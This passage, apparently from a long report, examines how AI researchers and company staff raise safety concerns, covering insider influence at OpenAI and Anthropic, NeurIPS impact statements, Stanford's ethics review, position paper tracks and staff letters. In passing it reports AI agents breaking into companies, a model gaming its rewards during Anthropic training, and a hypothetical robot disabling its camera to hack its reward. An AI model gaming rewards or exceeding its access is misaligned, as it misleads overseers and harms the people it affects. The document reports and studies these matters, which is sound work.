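Ellen's most convincing point is that companies drop commitments under competitive pressure. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI did not deliver the computing power it had promised. Zarkesh points out that Anthropic has removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

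In the discussion under Ellen's post, one commenter answered that people in an organisation gradually come to share beliefs, so a company without worried employees would behave worse. The commenter thought that worried capabilities engineers might have even more influence than safety staff, because they see more of what the company is developing and colleagues can't dismiss their concern as part of the job. The commenter also feared that if they left, less careful people would replace them.

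Ellen asked why, if insiders were a useful check, none of them had become whistleblowers. The commenter said there was nothing to report yet, because existing systems posed no danger to humanity, and expected people to speak up when that changed. That answer was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that AI agents have broken into real companies. However, Coxon, Hubinger and the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed have spoken up since.

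Finally, Ellen believes that nobody can invent general safety methods fast enough to keep up with increasingly complex systems. If she is right, safety research would also fail at a university or at LawZero, so her objection is to safety research in general more than to jobs at particular companies. The other objections do not justify avoiding every safety job at an AI company either, but they are good reasons to refuse one that offers neither special access nor any say in what the company does.

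### Which decisions have insiders changed?

Companies rarely publish their internal arguments, so outsiders usually learn what a company decided without learning who persuaded it. The clearest cases are these.

| Decision | Source | Evidence of insiders' influence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises 20% of its compute, July 2023 | Public announcement | Sutskever and Leike wrote it, but the company reportedly did not deliver |
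| Anthropic discards three days of training, February 2026 | The company | Monitoring revealed the problem during training |
| Anthropic reassigns about 150 engineers, April 2026 | The company | It says its security team directed the effort |
| Anthropic invites outside evaluators, September 2026 | Amodei's promise, and Zarkesh | Some staff wanted more coordination, but nobody has said who persuaded Amodei |
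| OpenAI cancels the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | The company | It cited safety, but nobody has said who pressed for it |

Insiders had the clearest effect when Anthropic discarded the training and reassigned the engineers. In both cases, staff were dealing with a specific technical problem within their responsibilities. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own post, and the company benefits from appearing careful, though it also admitted embarrassing mistakes there.

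The larger decisions are harder to attribute. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also set OpenAI back less than it might seem, since Zvi was discussing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #195* by November. He mentions that OpenAI now has outside evaluators, whom he calls "somewhat embedded". The three dismissed researchers had asked for independent monitors in their October letter, but OpenAI had already committed to having them.

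None of these cases shows an insider persuading a frontier company to stop building more capable models. Insiders may have had more influence than these cases suggest, because a researcher who privately talks a manager out of a reckless experiment leaves no public record. But someone deciding whether to stay can't count on having this kind of influence, since people without it can just as easily believe they have it.

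Before he transfers, Marek could ask how much computing power the safety team received last quarter, who can refuse its requests, and what its members may tell outside evaluators. He should get the answers in writing, with actual amounts, because OpenAI publicly promised the Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, and the team still had to keep asking for processors.

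## The impact statements required by NeurIPS in 2020

Most AI researchers, unlike the staff of frontier companies, can't take a concern to the managers who decide what to build, but they can raise it in their papers. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began requiring every submission to discuss how the work might affect society. Joseph Redmon announced during an argument about this rule that he had given up computer vision. The rule made it easier for researchers who had doubts but were staying in the field to speak, because they no longer had to persuade their co-authors that a technical paper should discuss harm.

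The 2012 LessWrong commenter wanted researchers to express their changed beliefs in their work, and the impact statements gave thousands of NeurIPS authors a place to do so. Most of these authors probably had no changed beliefs to express, so the statements are an imperfect test of the idea, but they do show what researchers write when statements are required.

### What NeurIPS asked for

NeurIPS told authors to cover both good and bad outcomes, including ethical aspects and future consequences for society. The statement came after the main text and did not count towards the eight-page limit. The official guidance was brief, and a group of researchers including Jan Leike, later of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published their own fuller guide.

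Authors could also write that a discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. That is reasonable for a theorem, but it also exempts much of the work that worries people like Wei Dai. Ines's method for cheaper training, for example, would qualify because it helps with nearly every application. Wei Dai objected to the combined effect of many projects that each look harmless, but NeurIPS asked authors only about their own work.

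NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked reviewers to answer yes, no or partially to whether a paper adequately addressed the effects of the work. The answer mattered little, because NeurIPS had promised not to reject a paper solely for its statement. Reviewers also had to flag work that raised ethical concerns, such as a method whose main purpose was to injure people, without letting this affect their rating of the paper. If the area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, shared the concern, the paper went to ethics reviewers. *The Ethics Board*, a 2021 blog post, quotes NeurIPS describing a pool of 22 such reviewers, with expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), a flagged paper needed their approval for final acceptance.

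NeurIPS could therefore reject a paper because the work was harmful, but not because its authors had thought carelessly about harm. Authors who described a serious misuse of their method gained nothing by it and might have given a reviewer a reason to flag the paper, so it was safer to say little.

### What 1,898 statements contained

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers at the conference. The average statement had 169 words, about seven sentences, and half had 138 words or fewer. The shortest read "Not applicable". The length of the statements and researchers' willingness to write them varied a good deal by subject.

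| Main subject | Papers | Average words | Opted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 117 | 25% |
| Optimization | 125 | 118 | 24% |
| Applications | 283 | 203 | 2% |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 211 | 1% |
| All papers | 1,898 | 169 | 10% |

Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt. They read the 361 shorter ones and classed 185 as opting out. That total includes 45 of the 74 statements they found ambiguous, so another reader could have counted anywhere from 140 to 214 opt-outs, or 7 to 11 per cent. The share of authors who avoided the question is probably higher, because it is easy to write more than 60 words without saying anything. However, three quarters of the theory papers had a real statement, although NeurIPS had told their authors that they didn't need to write one.

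Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" to see whether authors emphasised benefits over harms. The average statement had 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Synonyms of "strength" appeared in 60 per cent of statements and synonyms of "limitation" in 37 per cent. They call the measure crude. An author who writes that a method could help hospitals has described a benefit without using any of the listed words, so the actual emphasis on benefits may be greater.

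Even so, 80 per cent of the statements contained a synonym of "negative". Only 2 per cent of the highly cited papers from 2008 to 2019 that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned possible harm. The samples and measures differ, and a statement can use such a word without describing a harm, but the gap is so large that the rule probably led many authors to mention harm who otherwise wouldn't have.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and, as Ashurst and colleagues report, found mentions of bias in 24 per cent, robustness and reliability in 21 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent, the environment and interpretability in 10 per cent each, and labour in 6 per cent. Some authors left out negative effects, others declared that there were none, and some discussed only the effects on their own technical field.

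The danger that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended is not among these themes. Perhaps few authors worried about this in 2020, or perhaps they thought it out of place in a paper about one algorithm. Redmon's concerns were also uncommon. The word "surveillance" appears 79 times across all 1,898 statements, compared with 238 for "medical". Statements in computer vision, his old field, averaged 166 words, while those in language processing averaged 223, excluding one very long statement from OpenAI.

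### An hour or two per paper

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers about the rule. Of these, 74 per cent had submitted a paper. They shared the anonymous survey through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media, which probably attracted people with strong opinions. A large majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one hour. About 84 per cent had written it without help from anyone outside the team.

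More than three quarters of the submitters surveyed thought that reviewers had ignored the impact statement. Almost 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would judge it, yet 43 per cent were confident that theirs was adequate. Most of those who spent under an hour on the statement had their papers accepted. These percentages are rough because the sample included only 37 submitters, but they are consistent with the short statements that Ashurst and colleagues found.

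Some respondents valued having to reflect, but another complained, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The complaint is partly fair, because it is hard to foresee what people will do with a general method. Several respondents said they weren't qualified to try, and Roger Grosse had made a similar point against Redmon. But researchers who can't foresee the uses of their work would do better to ask someone for help than to guess for an hour, and only about 16 per cent of respondents had looked for outside support.

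92 per cent of respondents said examples would have helped them most. One respondent predicted that authors would soon take "inspiration" from the previous year's papers and that the statements would become a formality.

### The statement in the GPT-3 paper

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, or about 26 times the average. The statement covers misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors contributed mainly to this analysis, and a list at the end of the paper credits them for it. The paper won one of the conference's Best Paper awards, so they received the kind of recognition that researchers usually get for technical results.

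The same paper showed that a very large model could pick up a new task from a few examples, which gave other companies an obvious reason to build large models too. Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and their co-authors were concerned about the dangers.

Disclosing a risk does not change the work, though it helps when somebody can act on the information. A company that reads about bias in GPT-3 can test for it before using the model, and a government can ask OpenAI what it is doing about misuse. But nobody who used GPT-3 could undo the encouragement that its success gave to competitors. To reduce that effect, OpenAI would have had to delay the paper, leave out details or not train the model, and NeurIPS asked for none of these. Redmon had faced the same problem on a smaller scale when he published a warning together with a faster detector.

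The statement had some use. Without the rule, OpenAI would almost certainly still have published GPT-3, and readers would have known less about its faults. But the case shows that a paper can discuss harm carefully and still speed up the field, and that the conference will reward papers that do both.

### The checklist and the ready-made sentence

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. The conference's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in where to discuss the impact of their work. The chairs introduced a list of questions on good research practice, including whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Answering no would not by itself be grounds for rejection.

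The change helped candid authors in one respect, because the chairs told reviewers to reward honesty about harms and limitations. They also put the checklist in the paper template, hoping that authors would think about the questions earlier. But any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit. NeurIPS raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space to discuss effects on society, though authors could use it for another experiment instead.

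Ethics reviewers could comment on a flagged paper, but only the chairs could reject it, and they reserved this for extreme cases. In its review of the 2021 process, NeurIPS reported that it had conditionally accepted a small number of papers and rejected one on ethical grounds.

Other conferences adopted the practice in weaker or stronger forms. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) notes that CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work. NeurIPS still uses its checklist in 2026.

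ICML requires an impact statement, but its template supplies a sentence for authors who have little to say. It states that the work has many potential consequences for society, none of which the authors feel they must highlight. This saves time for someone who has proved a minor theorem. It also makes leaving out the consequences very easy to defend, because authors who use the sentence admit that consequences exist without naming any, while a reader could dispute a claim that the statement was "not applicable".

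There seems to be no published count of how many ICML papers use the standard sentence saying they have no particular impact to report. Anyone could make one, since the wording is standard and the papers are public. The total would be a poor measure of how worried researchers are, because many papers really do have nothing particular to report. A more useful count would cover only papers on making large models more capable, where that claim is hard to justify.

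### Stanford holds back the money

Funding bodies have asked about the wider effects of research for much longer than conferences have. But as *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out, they tend to ask about public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. University review boards protect people who take part in studies, and under US rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn.

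Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe an alternative that they set up at Stanford University, the Ethics and Society Review. It works with grants from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI:

1. Applicants submit a statement with their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and explain what they will do about them in the design of the project.
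2. The institute picks the proposals it would like to fund on their scientific merit.
3. At least two members of a panel read each of these, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel includes anthropologists, computer scientists, doctors and philosophers.
4. The panel either passes the proposal with comments or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The institute releases the money only when this process has ended. It makes the final decision itself.

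Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so Bernstein and colleagues began requiring applicants to say how they would reduce the risk.

In its first year, the panel handled 41 proposals and asked 16 of the teams to respond. It eventually supported all 41. Panel members raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned in 26 of the 35 smaller projects.

It is less clear how many projects changed. Researchers from 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey, and 58 per cent of them said the review had influenced their design. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name something specific they had changed. One of these, an engineer studying well-being in buildings, had made privacy central to the research question. Six were too early in their projects to name a change but expected one, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher had already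 collected the data that the panel's comments concerned, so could not act on them. Nearly every NeurIPS author was in that position when writing a statement.

The panel can be quite lenient. One team wanted to analyse satellite images for environmental purposes, much as Redmon does now. The team acknowledged that authoritarian states might use its models for surveillance but made the replaceability argument, saying such states could already collect the data they needed. Panel members replied that the team was relying on an assumption and that naming a misuse doesn't prevent it, but they passed the proposal without asking for a response. Another team was designing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. The panel withheld money, and after several exchanges the researchers promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper they wrote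 about it, so the main result was more impact statements.

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80 per cent of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. The institute gives no figure for how many projects changed, but it describes one team that planned to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. Examples in the application form helped the team realise that someone could use the tool to design poisons, and the panel pressed them to do more about this risk. The team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel voluntarily. The panel then began developing a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

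These results come from the people who run the review. They did not measure what researchers thought beforehand, and a few applicants had chosen the grant because of the review. The evidence that the review was popular is still fairly convincing. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Bernstein says he had expected complaints about red tape, but every survey respondent was willing to go through the review again. Some may have had practical reasons, since 73 per cent thought it made public criticism of their project less likely.

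A conference could not review every paper this way. Stanford's panel had about 15 members, who each read roughly five proposals. NeurIPS received over 9,400 submissions in 2020, so its 22 ethics reviewers would have had more than 400 each. Companies are better placed to do it, because they already decide who gets staff and processors. Bernstein and colleagues suggest tying a similar review to the approval of new positions. Marek's employer could also require one before a large training run, though the reviewers would need the authority to delay it.

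### Looking for an effect on what people study

None of these studies names a researcher who changed topic after writing a NeurIPS statement. The timing alone makes such a change unlikely, because authors write the statement after months of work on the paper. If they conclude that the paper is harmful, they can keep it from readers only by abandoning that work. Unlike Stanford's panel, NeurIPS reviewers had no power to press authors about harms, and reviewers, employers and funders gave authors little credit for raising them. Abuhamad and Rheault suggest a prize for the best statement. That would encourage more careful writing, but the GPT-3 paper would have been a leading candidate in 2020, so the prize would not necessarily reward a change of direction.

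The statements could also have led some researchers to change direction without anyone noticing. Ashurst and colleagues studied only accepted papers, so an author who began a statement, became uneasy and abandoned the project would not appear in their data. Other authors may have finished the paper but chosen their next topic differently. The statements have been harder to study since 2021, because authors can now discuss impacts anywhere in the paper.

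Researchers could look for a delayed effect of the rule by tracking people who submitted to NeurIPS in 2020 and similar people who published that year only at conferences without such a rule. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 per cent of each group moved into safety research in the three years before the rule, and that 7 per cent of the NeurIPS group and 6 per cent of the other group did so in the three years after. The rule could then account for about one percentage point of the NeurIPS group's increase. A real comparison would be harder to interpret, because many people submit to several conferences and authors who never submit to NeurIPS may differ in other ways.

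A simpler approach would start with the authors whose statements were unusually frank. If most of them are still doing the same kind of work, the rule probably changed few people's direction. If many have moved, interviewers would have to ask them why, because a frank statement may only have recorded a doubt the author already had. The interviewers could also ask whether they kept any promises they made.

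## Position papers at ICML and NeurIPS

A researcher whose argument is too long for an impact statement can make it in a position paper. ICML opened a track for these papers in 2024 and NeurIPS did in 2025, so researchers can now publish a peer-reviewed paper entirely about a change in their views. This is closer to what the LessWrong commenter wanted than anything the 2020 rule allowed.

### What the conferences ask for

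*ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) announced the first position paper track, which aimed to highlight papers that stimulate discussion of timely topics. Reviewers of ordinary ICML papers look for original research and new results, but ICML tells reviewers of position papers to judge mainly whether the position is compelling and deserves more attention, even if they disagree with it. The 2026 rules require authors to state the position in the title and answer at least one credible opposing view in the main text. Reviewers also check whether the paper makes clear who should do what. ICML doesn't ask for a separate impact statement, because the paper itself should explain its impact.

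NeurIPS judges position papers, like its other papers, on novelty, rigour and significance, but accepts a wider range of evidence for them, including methods from other disciplines. It warns that the urgency of a position does not excuse a weak argument for it. This warning is relevant to anyone writing about human extinction, who may be tempted to rely on the size of the danger instead of evidence. NeurIPS may also reject a position paper that clearly fits another of its tracks.

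The position paper tracks are small. In 2026, ICML received 743 position papers and 23,918 main-track papers, so position papers were 3 per cent of the two combined (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). NeurIPS received 657 position papers in 2025 (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025, *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*) and 969 in 2026.

In its first year, the position paper track at NeurIPS accepted 40 of the 496 papers it fully considered, or about 8 per cent (NeurIPS 2025). The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 that year, or about 25 per cent, according to conference figures quoted in Brunelle's *NeurIPS 2025 Retrospective*. The position track's chairs wanted to give a few papers a lot of publicity, and they rejected some with high scores. Authors could not discuss changes with their reviewers. About 35 per cent of reviewers were unresponsive,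 which delayed decisions so much that some authors missed the deadline for submitting to another conference.

For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) promised a discussion period for authors and reviewers, and standards closer to those of its other tracks. It also listed "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society" as an example of a welcome topic, so the chairs appear open to criticism of the field.

NeurIPS requires people to write their position papers substantially themselves, and that year software that detects AI-written text flagged many of the submissions. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 papers without review and required proof of compliance for another 123. One accepted form of proof was an online draft whose version history showed the argument before any AI editing, so keeping early drafts can help anyone who uses AI to polish their English.

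### What the author gains

Researchers who change their views about AI can publish them as position papers, which ICML and NeurIPS include in their proceedings alongside technical papers. They can also easily state their views on a personal website, and dsoiffer, in *AI Stance*, urges people in machine learning to do so if they are able to. But an employer has no reason to count a web page as research, whereas a position paper is a peer-reviewed publication that its author can list on a CV.

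Ines could write a position paper alone, without her co-authors' agreement. NeurIPS reviewers don't see authors' names, so they couldn't dismiss her for being a student. But her supervisor, whose recommendation she needs, would see her name on the published paper. She might do best to argue that anyone who publishes a cheaper training method should also report how it affects a model's safeguards. That position follows from her worry, and her supervisor could accept it without agreeing that his own research does harm.

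A hiring committee might value a position paper less than a technical one. Yang and colleagues suggest that committees may see a proposal for a new direction as speculation, and that junior researchers have the most to lose from this. They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it.

### An audit of the 2025 papers

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues published an audit of the 191 position papers from 2025 that they could obtain with at least one complete review. About half came from ICML and half from NeurIPS, and the sample included both accepted and rejected papers. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to classify each paper three times into one of four categories, and took the majority result.

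| What the paper mainly does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a change to an existing practice | 143 | 74.9% |
| Proposes a new direction for the field | 33 | 17.3% |
| Describes the state of the field | 11 | 5.8% |
| Predicts where the field is heading | 4 | 2.1% |

The audit suggests that most authors use the tracks to improve how the field does things, for example by arguing that a benchmark has become too easy. Far fewer seem to argue that the field should do something else, such as treat safety as a mainstream research subject.

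Reviewers don't seem to be the reason. NeurIPS reviewers score papers from 1 to 10 and ICML reviewers from 1 to 5, so Yang and colleagues doubled the ICML scores to compare them. Papers proposing a new direction then averaged 6.29, and papers proposing a change to existing practice averaged 6.24. Without the doubling, papers proposing a new direction would have appeared to score much higher, because two thirds of them were at NeurIPS, where a middling score is 5 or 6 instead of 3.

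But the audit is missing most rejected papers, because the conferences do not publish those that authors withdraw. It includes only 55 of the 456 papers that NeurIPS considered but did not accept in 2025. If reviewers gave low scores to papers proposing new directions, and the authors then withdrew them, the audit would get the same result, few such papers with respectable scores. The nearly equal ratings are therefore good evidence only about the papers that are still public.

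The coding is also less reliable than it looks. A second language model agreed with Gemini on 85 per cent of the categories, but it had seen Gemini's answers. One person who had not seen them agreed on 81 per cent. Yang and colleagues point out that this figure makes no allowance for chance, which matters because three quarters of the papers are in one category. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If that person used the four categories as often as Gemini did, chance alone would give agreement on 59.5 per cent, and

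κ = (0.81 − 0.595) / (1 − 0.595) = 0.53,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is a moderate result. It leaves little doubt that papers on existing practice are the majority, but the true number of papers proposing new directions could easily be a good deal higher or lower than 33.

Neither category shows whether an author is worried. One of the audited papers argues that researchers should test computation in living neurons, a new direction with no obvious connection to harm. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, also in the audit, challenges the aim of many frontier companies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's list for ICML 2026 includes *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. Researchers do publish such views in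 the tracks, but nobody has counted how many changed their minds before doing so.

### Giving other researchers something to build on

Yang and colleagues argue that research agendas rarely shift through argument alone. They think agendas shift when an argument comes with something others can build on, test or dispute, such as a way of measuring a problem, a small working example or a plan for experiments. To support this, they discuss famous work from 2012 to 2022, including AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular; the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models; and the two main papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They say they chose these examples by hand and that the comparison is not statistical.

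Hand-picked examples can mislead here because people tend to remember the successes. Plenty of forgotten papers also came with a dataset or a plan for experiments, and without counting them, no one can tell whether including either makes a shift more likely. Yang and colleagues also include Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay arguing that general methods using more computing power win in the long run. Sutton released no tool or dataset with the essay, yet it is one of the best-known arguments in the field.

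Their own data also seems to weaken the comparison. They ran the same coding on most of the historical examples. Gemini classed AlexNet, the Transformer and InstructGPT as releases of new models, which no 2025 position paper offered. But it classed the 2017 RLHF paper and the two papers on adversarial examples as measurement studies. These were the most common type in 2025, with 88 of the 191 papers, and another 32 proposed an experiment. Nearly two thirds of the 2025 papers therefore came with the same kind of material as some of the papers that changed the field. If few of them change it, a lack of such material won't fully explain why.

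The conferences' rules may explain why position papers rarely come with a new dataset (only three did). NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and may reject position papers that belong there. In 2026 it also began inviting "Concept & Feasibility" papers to its main track, for very original ideas too large to prove in one paper (NeurIPS, 2026). An author with both an argument and something others can build on may therefore do better to submit outside the position paper track.

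Even so, the advice is sensible for a worried researcher. The people Gates interviewed wanted problems close to their own skills, and an experiment they can run suits them better than an appeal to change priorities. Authors could also say what would prove them wrong, which only one of the 191 papers did explicitly.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the historical example closest to what a worried researcher might write. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané released it in June 2016, when they worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot.

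| Problem | How the robot might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its camera |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in a socket |
| Distributional shift | Habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory |

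"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviews earlier work on each problem it describes and suggests experiments. To study side effects, for example, a researcher could give a simulated agent a simple task in a room full of vases and see whether it learns to avoid them without being told to. A graduate student could start on this without a large budget and without accepting any view about superintelligence.

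In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple games in which an agent moves around a grid. Four of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* have their own game. The RLHF paper of the same year, by Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others, cited *Concrete Problems* and reduced the human judgement needed for training, which is part of scalable oversight. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for research on safe exploration. The vocabulary of *Concrete Problems* also lasted. In 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training because a model was gaming its rewards, which is the paper's second problem, reward hacking.

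It is much less clear that the paper caused all this, because money for safety research was already arriving. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from technology, gave about $7 million to 37 safety projects, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave $5.5 million to a new safety centre at Berkeley two months after the paper appeared, and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI and DeepMind were also hiring safety researchers. A student who took up one of the five problems in 2017 may have done so because of the paper or because people could now earn a salary working on it.

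The people who worked on the problems listed in the paper had often helped write it. Amodei and Christiano both went on to lead safety research at OpenAI, where they could work on those problems. The paper may have described plans they would have carried out anyway.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, among its five problems. Yet this became one of the largest parts of safety research, and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, helped pioneer interpretability. If the list had directed the field, research on its five problems should have grown faster than research on those left off. Interpretability is only one case, but it suggests that people and funding mattered at least as much as the list.

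The paper probably made safety easier to enter for machine learning researchers who disliked talk of superintelligence. To test this, someone could find researchers who first published on one of the five problems between 2016 and 2019, exclude anyone with ties to the six authors or their employers, and ask the rest what drew them to it. Memories would be unreliable by now, but early drafts and grant applications might help.

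*Concrete Problems* also complicates the audit. Yang and colleagues call it the closest on their list to a pure position paper, and credit it with shaping much later alignment research. Yet Gemini classed it as proposing a change to existing practice. They reply that the coding measures what a paper claims, not its later influence. That is fair, but some of the 143 papers in that category may also set new directions, so the 17.3 per cent is little cause for concern.

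"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" didn't need a position track, and none existed when it was posted online in 2016. It spread partly because Google and OpenAI, where several of its authors worked, were already famous. A track is more useful to someone like Ines, who isn't well known.

### Admitting error in print

Researchers who think one of their earlier papers did harm may want to say so, but machine learning conferences offer little room for this. They rarely attach corrections to published papers, and they can't force authors to withdraw work after accepting it. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a track where researchers could submit critiques of their own or other people's papers. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticised.

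They argue that criticism currently reaches few readers. Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, has almost 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers have to piece this dispute together from comments scattered online. A published critique of one well-known paper on adversarial examples has about 2 per cent as many citations as the original.

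Refutations can already get into the main tracks, and one won an award at NeurIPS, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being criticised or have ties to its authors. A new track could also encourage quarrels, so they would have reviewers reject petty points and personal attacks, and would let the original authors respond. Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a team that disputed another group's defence against adversarial attacks and later had to revise its claims because of errors in its own experiments.

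NeurIPS published the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues in its own position track, but no conference appears to have created a track under that name. The closest development is at NeurIPS 2026. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers try to repeat published results, had become an official track. The conference's main track also lists "Negative Results" as a contribution type that authors can choose. The challenge began in 2018, long before the proposal, so Schaeffer and colleagues can't take much credit for its new status. They also wanted a broader track that would accept criticism of a paper's conclusions even when its results can be reproduced.

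That broader version would suit a worried researcher better, because the results usually hold up. Suppose Ines's first paper said that cheaper training would mainly help small universities. The experiments are sound, but she no longer believes that claim. She could report who has used the method since, which would give readers and reviewers evidence to check, as a statement of regret alone would not.

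Psychology has a precedent. In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses", confident postures that she had helped make famous. Her statement helped inspire the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which asked psychologists to say which of their own published findings they no longer trusted and why, and to take responsibility for the mistakes. In 2021 Julia Rohrer and colleagues published 13 of these statements in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*.

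Thirteen is a small number for a whole discipline, and the project's survey suggests that many more could have come forward. Of just over 300 researchers who responded, 44 per cent said they had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, but few had made this public. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share may be lower. Still, many researchers evidently have doubts about their own work that they don't share with colleagues, and there is no obvious reason why AI should be different.

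An AI version would face a difficulty that the psychologists did not, because a researcher who says that a method is dangerously good at something advertises it, whereas Carney gave people a reason to stop using power poses when she disowned them. Co-authors may also resent the statement more than they would an admission of error. They can check an error together, but here a colleague is accusing them of doing harm when they may think they did good.

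A dozen researchers could write one position paper in which each names a paper they would now hold back or publish differently, and explains what changed their mind. Each would attract less attention than Joseph Redmon did on Twitter, and a hiring committee would find it harder to treat any one of them as eccentric. The paper would fit the tracks' current rules as long as they also argued for something, such as a test that future papers on the same subject should include.

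### Safety's share of AI papers

If researchers who voice changed views shift the field's priorities, safety should eventually make up a larger share of its research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. The annual number roughly quadrupled, but safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. The count included work on making systems robust and interpretable as well as on alignment, so the share of papers about AI pursuing goals nobody intended must have been much smaller.

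The count ends before the position paper tracks began and just as ChatGPT came out, so it doesn't measure the effect of either. Later counts can be compared with it only if they use the same definition. Adding fairness or privacy to the definition could raise the share a great deal even if no one had changed what they work on.

Raw counts of safety papers are even easier to misread. Kim and colleagues report that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. If safety papers had stayed at 2 per cent of submissions throughout, their number would have nearly quadrupled, from about 130 to about 490, without any change in the field's priorities.

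A real rise in the share would have several possible causes. ChatGPT made Yoshua Bengio, and probably many others, more concerned about safety. Governments and charities have put more money into safety, and companies have hired people to make their products reliable. Some researchers will also have relabelled capabilities research as safety, as Ren and colleagues complain. Position papers appeared during the same period, and their authors were reacting to the same events as everyone else.

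The first NeurIPS track offers a way to separate some of these causes. It had room for only 40 papers and rejected a number with high scores, so someone could compare the accepted papers with the rejected ones that scored about as well. If research on the accepted papers' subjects grew faster over the next few years, the publicity probably helped. With so few papers, only a large difference would be visible, and many of the rejected authors will have posted their papers online anyway. The comparison would also measure only what the conference added, because an argument already circulating among researchers might have persuaded people without the conference.

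## Staff letters at AI companies, 2018 to 2026

Employees who want a contract canceled or a product delayed have to persuade their managers or the government, because the researchers who read position papers can't do either. They often write together, since a manager can easily ignore or punish one person. Hirschman's term for this is "voice", and most people who sign keep their jobs. Three such letters have had quite different results.

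| Letter | Signatories | Demand | Response | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff on Project Maven, April 2018 | About 4,000 employees | Cancel a Pentagon contract and never build warfare technology | Google let the contract run out and pledged not to build AI weapons | Google has dropped the pledge and signed a broader military contract |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | 13 current and former staff, 11 of them from OpenAI | Freedom to criticise, and safe ways to report risks | OpenAI welcomed debate and promised nothing new | California law gives some staff part of what they asked for |
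| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 employees at launch, 1,386 by September | US support for tools to slow AI development if necessary | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | The companies have promised outside evaluators, but the White House has refused a slowdown |

### Google and Project Maven

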